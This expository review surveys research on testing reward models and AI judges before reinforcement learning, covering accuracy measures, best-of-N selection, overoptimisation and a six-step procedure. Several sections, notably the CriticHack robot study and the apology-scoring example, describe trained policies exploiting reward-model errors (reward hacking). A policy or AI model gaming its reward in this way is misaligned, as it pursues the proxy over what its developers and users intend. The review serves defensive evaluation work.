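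Reward variance can't directly explain why the thinking judges did worse, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice and not the size of any score. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the two types may make their mistakes on different pairs. Let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to that of the worse one. The loss for a correct label is $\ell_+=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and the loss for a wrong one is $\ell_-=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so a mistake changes the gradient by

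$$
\nabla\ell_--\nabla\ell_+=\beta\,\nabla\Delta.
$$

The gradient $\nabla\Delta$ differs from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions. The training pairs also come from the policy as it changes, while the accuracy test used stories written by people. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure how much either effect contributed.

#### How much of the reversal is real?

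The answer-only judges learned from labelled examples, while the thinking judges learned through GRPO, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The difference in training could account for some or all of the gap.

The reference scorer is a more serious problem, because it is also an answer-only Qwen3 model trained on labelled examples. If it shares biases with the answer-only judges, it will overrate policies trained with them. Stories from these policies did become formulaic. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best checkpoint began with the same line. Few readers would want this repetition, but the reference scorer rated the stories highly.

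Raychev and colleagues checked some of the results with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It preferred the story from the answer-only run in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%), which they call inconclusive. The reference scorer's ratings imply a much higher share. For 4-billion-parameter judges, the answer-only story won 17 of 40 comparisons (42.5%), where the Elo gap implies 69%. For 14-billion-parameter judges, it won 25 of 40 (62.5%), where the gap implies 82%. The Elo gaps are uncertain and the second judge scored few stories, but part of the answer-only advantage probably exists only in the reference scorer's ratings.

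The thinking judges were more accurate, but the policies trained with them were no better by the standard the judges had learned to imitate. It is unknown whether readers would have preferred the stories from the answer-only runs.

### Less accurate grades with fewer ties

For AI judges that use a rubric, the format of the verdict can matter more for training than its accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges that mark each criterion true or false with judges that grade it from 0 to 10. They trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies. They measured the judges' accuracy by comparing individual verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models.

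With GPT-OSS-20B, switching to grades from 0 to 10 lowered accuracy in all four combinations of policy and subject, but the policies trained on these grades did better in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B, the switch raised accuracy in three of four combinations, but the policies trained on these grades did better in only three of eight comparisons.

Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest fewer ties as a likely reason for the gains. Finer grades reduced the share of tied rewards in every setting, so GRPO had more differences to learn from.

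The gains were small, however. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they averaged about one point out of 100, and many were no larger than the variation between runs. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final policies and was one of the three models that supplied the accuracy labels, so a preference particular to the GPT-OSS family could have affected both the grades and the labels.

Accuracy and training results also favored the same order of verdict and explanation. Judges that gave the verdict first had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. With the weaker judge, this order was best or tied for best every time. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its explanation first, the explanation may lead it to a wrong verdict.

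### A harmful error hidden in the average

*RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of robots trained with it in simulation. The reward models scored videos of a robot attempting a task, and the paper measured accuracy by the average error of these scores on new videos. Average error reflects the size of the scores as well as their order, which may be one reason it predicted training results well.

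A reward model can improve a robot's success rate and also teach it something harmful. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, so they could measure the arm's true performance directly.

Robometer looked accurate at first. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, however, the success scored higher only 54% of the time. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, and successes beat the other failures about 91% of the time, which gives

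$$
0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85.
$$

After training, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

Exponential tilting explains why both outcomes became more common. If $p(c)$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, then with a strong KL penalty,

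$$
\frac{d\log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)}\approx\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].
$$

An outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the overall average, even if another outcome scores higher. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes therefore scored far above average, mainly because at first the robot usually failed to open any drawer properly.

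In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube nearby. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one, and the outcome depended on which of the two scored higher. From these scores, Luo and colleagues predicted before training that Robometer would encourage the wrong choice in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Across nine studies, seven of them with predictions made in advance, comparing average scores in this way correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true reward.

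The results for RoboReward-8B, the reward model from the *RoboReward* project, show how both findings can hold. Training the drawer-opening robot with it raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have considered the reward model useful. The problem also occurred with a physical robot. In 120 attempts per condition, training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

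This is the strongest evidence here that a harmful error can occur despite good overall accuracy, because the study doesn't use a learned model as a proxy for true quality. However, it covers only two simulated tasks, and Luo and colleagues chose tasks in which a robot could easily act on the wrong object.

### The worst judge was the best selector

Benchmark scores don't always predict selection either. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built small reward models for image captions by adding one trained layer to a frozen Qwen3-VL model. They trained most of these to score a real caption above a copy with an altered detail, such as a red fence changed to blue. They trained one instead on a policy's own outputs, which automatic checks had sorted into correct and incorrect.

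The reward model trained on the policy's outputs had the lowest accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of judgments about images and text. It scored 61.5%, while two reward models trained on altered captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. But it was the best at choosing among 16 captions from the policy. The captions it chose mentioned objects missing from the image 5.1 percentage points less often than captions from ordinary decoding. The reward models trained on altered captions brought no clear improvement.

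This probably happened because the benchmark mostly compares responses by other models, whose mistakes differ from those the selector has to detect in this policy's responses. But the reward model had an advantage, because the automatic check that labelled its captions was also the measure of success. On question answering, where Li and colleagues used a different measure, this reward model only matched the one with the highest benchmark score.

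Reward models with similar scores on one test could also differ much more on another. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on separate subsets of the altered captions. The models scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, but 72.0% and 78.4% on the part of VL-RewardBench that tests for invented details.

The experiment doesn't show that the best selector also gives the best training results. One round of DPO reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 44.6% to 41.4% when the automatic checks chose the training pairs, to 41.2% when the pairs were random, and to 39.0% when a reward model trained on altered captions chose them. Li and colleagues consider these differences too small to show that the choice of pairs matters.

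The failure does not extend to all judges. In earlier work, VL-RewardBench accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with best-of-N results on a set of difficult questions about images. That work compared full language models acting as judges, which probably differed more in overall ability than these small reward models did.

### What the reference scorers leave uncertain

The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues used a reward model as the reference scorer, in place of true quality, to measure both the accuracy of the proxy reward models and the quality of the trained policies. This probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be for human preferences. If the reference scorer wrongly favours long answers, a proxy with the same bias will look accurate, and a policy trained on it will score well for writing long answers. The risk is greater in the study by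 Wen and colleagues, because all ten of their reward models came from the same base model and training data. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different reference scorer and with a GPT model as the judge.

A biased reference scorer can also make a gap appear where none exists, as may partly have happened with the answer-only judges. But biased scorers can't account for the whole gap. Malik and colleagues used tests that mostly have checkable answers, and Luo and colleagues read the outcomes from a simulator. In both cases, reward models that looked good on fixed data gave disappointing or harmful results in training.

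But test scores and simulators don't measure what people prefer. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and had people compare the results on a large crowdsourcing platform. They checked which of 12 measures, taken across 12 domains, best predicted those human preferences. Few teams can repeat this for each new reward model because, as Frick and colleagues note, a full training run with human evaluation is prohibitively expensive.

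## How should a scorer be tested before a model is trained on it?

A good test uses outputs from the policy to be trained, focuses on the outputs the scorer ranks highest, and ends with a small training trial. Several measures improve on plain ranking accuracy for particular purposes, but none predicts the results of reinforcement learning well enough to replace the trial.

### Measures that favour the top

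Search engines have a similar problem, because users mostly look at the first few results. Search researchers therefore use measures that depend mainly on the top of the list. The simplest is *precision at k*, the share of the k highest-scored outputs that are good. It needs only a yes-or-no label for each of those outputs, but ignores their order.

*NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) uses graded quality and gives earlier positions more weight. If $q_i$ is the true quality of the output with the $i$-th highest score, then

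$$
\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{q_i}{\log_2(i+1)},
\qquad
\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of a perfect scorer}}.
$$

The table shows both measures for three scorers from the earlier examples, each tested on the same 100 outputs for one prompt. The outputs' true qualities are evenly spaced from 0.005 to 0.995, and the best ten count as good. Scorer A reverses the order of the top tenth, B orders only the top tenth correctly, and C puts the worst 1% above everything else.

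| Scorer | Ranking accuracy | Precision at 10 | NDCG at 10 | Quality of best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 100% | 0.977 | 0.915 |
| B | 19% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| C | 98% | 90% | 0.781 | 0.520 |

NDCG ranks the three scorers in the same order as best-of-64 does, while ranking accuracy puts the best of them last. But B, which gets a perfect score on both top-weighted measures, does worse than a random pick in best-of-2. So the right k depends on how hard the developer intends to optimise.

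For best-of-N, there is no need to guess at k. Suppose the developer has $M$ outputs for a prompt and knows the quality of each. Let $q_{(j)}$ be the quality of the output with the $j$-th lowest score. In a random draw of $N$ outputs, that output wins if it is in the draw and the other $N-1$ all come from the $j-1$ outputs below it. Expected quality is therefore

$$
\hat V(N)=\sum_{j=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\,q_{(j)}.
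$$

With $M=100$ and $N=64$, the highest-scored output gets 64% of the weight and the next one gets 23%. NDCG at 10 gives them 22% and 14%, so it puts much less weight on the top outputs than this optimiser does. One pool of outputs is enough to estimate the whole curve of quality against $N$, although at $N=M$ the estimate rests on a single output per prompt.

All these measures require knowing the true quality of many outputs for the same prompt. This is easy when a program can check the answers, but takes much more work when people have to grade them.

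### Picking the best of four

A benchmark can test selection with fewer labels if it gives the scorer one best output and several worse ones. *Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the best output gets the highest score. For $n$ prompts with $K$ outputs each,

$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{1}\bigl[r(x_i,y_i^+)>r(x_i,y_{i,j}^-)\bigr].
$$

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models and AI judges in this way. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles and four versions of the request, each worded to suit a different response. For example, the terse, formal response is the right choice when the request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, but the casual, wordy one is right when the request is for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

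The leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs but picked the best of four responses only 49.2% of the time. The highest result on sets of four was 49.3%, from a much larger Qwen3 model that ranked all four at once.

Zhou and Li conclude that good pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee effective selection. But most of the drop in accuracy from pairs to sets of four comes from the harder task, since guessing gets 50% of pairs right and only 25% of sets of four. If all scores have the same amount of normal noise and the best response scores higher on average, a best response that beats any one rival 70% of the time beats all three about 47% of the time. Skywork's 49.2% is slightly better than that, so these figures are not evidence of a special weakness in finding the best response.

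A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored each response separately got 43.8% and 20.0% on the two measures, both worse than guessing. This is probably because both measures count a tie as a failure, and AI judges often give tied scores.

Zhou and Li also reworded each request twice and checked whether each scorer still ranked the four responses in the same order. Skywork did for 58% of requests and the large Qwen3 model for only 16%, although the two were almost equally accurate. Scorers with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how stable their rewards would be. Zhou and Li didn't train any policies, so the effect on training is unknown.

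Best-of-N accuracy seems to predict actual selection better than pairwise accuracy does. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among five responses to prompts from outside benchmarks and measured how good the chosen responses were. Best-of-N accuracy generally correlated more strongly with these results than pairwise accuracy did. That is unsurprising, since the test and the outcome are nearly the same task. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning. RewardBench 2 also uses sets of four responses, and Malik and colleagues found that its scores predicted selection results much better than they predicted training results.

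### What predicted human ratings

Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scored response became the preferred example for DPO, and a response from a random position in the ranking became the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained models and three untrained ones.

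Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the model's rating from 1178 to 1216, while four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Larger reward models were not reliably better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest rating, 1172. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a rating of 1204, but the 20-billion-parameter version produced only 1173.

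The best predictor of these ratings was ordinary accuracy on pairs of responses that people had compared. Frick and colleagues also checked how well each reward model ranked 20 language models, using Spearman and Kendall correlations with the human ranking. These correlations had almost no relationship with the ratings after training. Evaluation metrics are meant to rank whole systems, so this is unusually direct evidence that a scorer can be good as a metric without being useful as a reward. Top-weighted measures, based on the correctness of the best of up to 32 answers, also predicted the ratings less well than pairwise accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that such measures matter more for training methods that carry a higher risk of overoptimisation than DPO does.

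Looking at a reward model's weakest area helped. Let $a_{m,c}$ be the accuracy of reward model $m$ on category $c$, such as mathematics or coding, and let $\bar a_c$ and $s_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of that accuracy across reward models. The worst-category score is

$$
\min_c\ \frac{a_{m,c}-\bar a_c}{s_c}.
$$

As Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories where a reward model scored lowest, nearly every measure correlated better with human ratings. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. An average can easily hide such areas. In *RMB*, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the ten leading reward models had a correlation of −0.57.

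A worst-category score works only if the tester has thought of the right category. For Robometer, the tester would have had to separate wrong-drawer failures from the rest. The category also has to matter for the training. InternLM2's smaller reward model preferred the correct program to an incorrect one only 44% of the time, yet the model trained with it was the third best, probably because most of the training prompts came from ordinary chats.

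With nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Frick and colleagues compared many measures and categories, so the highest correlation they found is probably an overestimate. All nine reward models also came from the top of RewardBench, and a correlation measured over a narrow range can be low even when the relationship is real.

### Building the test around overoptimisation

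Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, first measured how 14 reward models held up under increasingly strong selection, then looked for a cheap test that gave the same information. Two policies each wrote 1,024 answers to 500 mathematics problems. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Kim and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve from Gao and colleagues and calculated

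$$
\gamma=\frac{\int_0^{k}|f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^{k}f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d},
$$

where $f$ is the fitted gain in true quality when the reference scorer selects the answers, $g$ is the gain when the tested reward model selects them, and $k$ is the largest distance measured. They call $\gamma$ the "degree of overoptimization", but the name is slightly misleading. A scorer that chose at random would have $g=0$ and $\gamma=1$, though it would never make the answers worse. The measure is closer to one minus recovery, averaged over different strengths of selection.

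The measure $\gamma$ predicted the results of PPO well, with a squared correlation above 0.7, but computing it required each reward model to score more than 500,000 answers. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 designs for a smaller test. The table shows how closely six of them tracked $\gamma$ for one of the policies. A reward model passed an item only if it scored every correct answer above every incorrect one.

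| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Squared correlation with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
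| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and it was almost useless here. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. Kim and colleagues draw three lessons from the comparison:

- Correct and incorrect answers should differ as little as possible in anything except correctness.
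- Each item should include several comparisons, with a wide range of correct and incorrect answers.
- The answers should come from many models, since restyling one answer adds little variety.

The single outside models in these tests were not the policies that Kim and colleagues optimised, so answers from many models may work well partly because some resemble the policy's own answers. A developer who can sample from the policy can get relevant answers more directly.

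The designs that tracked $\gamma$ most closely weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One had a squared correlation of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ and 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO. Kim and colleagues see this as Goodhart's law applied to test design, but with 14 reward models the difference could easily be due to chance. They also found that the strict pass rule tracked best-of-N results more closely than it tracked PPO results, and suggest that PPO depends more on a stable signal than on perfect ranking.

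These correlations are far higher than those for general chat. Mathematics has clear right answers, and the tests used the same 500 problems as some of the outcomes being predicted. In a smaller check with nine reward models, a test built on the same principles predicted best-of-16 results for code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative.

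### Leaving out harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues used their finding that errors among below-average outputs rarely matter to define *harm-aware accuracy*, which forgives a mistake if every rejected output scores below the policy's average. Let $\bar V(x)$ be the average score of a sample of the policy's outputs for prompt $x$. Over a set $S$ of examples, each with one preferred output $y^+$ and several rejected outputs $y_k^-$,

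$$
\text{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Bigl[\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\bigl\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\bigr\}\Bigr].
$$

Suppose the average is 0.6 and the preferred output scores 0.3. If the rejected output scores 0.5, the pair counts as a mistake under plain accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected output scores 0.7, the pair counts as a mistake under both.

In the experiment with 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gain in reference score than plain accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the best available gain than choosing by plain accuracy. But the correlations for harm-aware accuracy stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to outputs that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

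Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the training set. The harm-aware version takes little extra work, since the developer only has to sample from the policy and can reuse the samples for every reward model.

The measure does not penalise a scorer for rating an excellent output below average, as long as the rejected outputs also score below average, even though training would then suppress the excellent output. It also describes only the start of training, because the average rises as the policy improves. In the earlier examples, scorer A gets 99%, B 44% and C 98%. B's figure is 25 points above its plain accuracy but still far below the other two, although B gives by far the best results under strong optimisation.

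Unlike these measures, calibration directly tests whether the gaps between scores are the right size. Most reward models imply a probability that people will prefer one output to another. When a calibrated model implies a 70% probability, people prefer that output 70% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy. They leave its effect on training to future work. Reward variance is easier to measure because it needs no labels, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest combining it with accuracy.

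### A procedure

These results suggest testing a scorer in six steps. The sample sizes below are examples for a developer who plans to use best-of-64 or train with about as much optimization pressure.

1. **Fix the optimiser and its strength.** This means choosing N, or the training method, the KL penalty and the length of the run. It costs nothing, and it determines which of the scorer's errors matter.

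2. **Sample from the policy.** For 300 prompts, 64 outputs each come to 19,200 outputs to generate and score, with no human work. If the budget is fixed, Wen and colleagues recommend more responses per prompt over more prompts. The developer can already check for ties and low reward variance at this point.

3. **Compare outputs within prompts.** People, or a program if the answers are checkable, judge which of two outputs is better. Some pairs should come from the whole range and others from the highest scores. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on accuracy is about four percentage points, so 500 is enough to reject a bad scorer but not to separate two similar ones. Results for each category need more pairs.

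4. **Check the top selections by hand.** Someone reads the highest-scored output for each of the 300 prompts. If none is seriously bad, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of best-of-64 selections are. Random outputs would give much weaker evidence for the same effort. If a type of bad output always gets the top score, it needs to make up only 0.016% of all outputs to win 1% of the time, and ruling that out would take about 19,000 random checks. With quality labels for more of the high-scoring outputs, Gui and colleagues' tail excess can also show whether a smaller N would be safer.

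5. **Run a small training trial.** The developer trains the policy briefly with each remaining scorer, using identical settings and more than one run, and has people compare the results. This is the most expensive step. Full training runs can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. Human votes add to the bill. About 400 comparisons measure a win rate to within five percentage points.

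6. **Retest as the policy changes.** Repeating steps 2 to 4 at five checkpoints means reading another 1,500 selected outputs and judging 2,500 more pairs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of what to look for, a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Its remedy is to keep updating the reward model with information from the policy's internal states, so that the policy can't exploit a fixed pattern.

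A short trial can underrate a reward that starts badly, as scorer B does, or overrate one that leads early but falls behind later. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* points out that judging a reward model by the policy it trains mixes up the quality of the reward with how well the training worked. The paper proposes a measure that requires no training.

Even a large sample can't rule out errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. A sample of 19,200 outputs has a 98% chance of missing a flaw that affects one output in a million. Yet at $\beta=0.05$, training on scores between 0 and 1 can multiply one output's probability relative to another's by up to about 485 million. Larger samples help very little. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2, and even the 1,024 answers per problem in Kim and colleagues' experiment reach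 only 5.9. Matching a training run with a KL divergence of 20 would take more than a billion samples per prompt. Retests during training can catch such a flaw only after the policy starts to produce the affected outputs.
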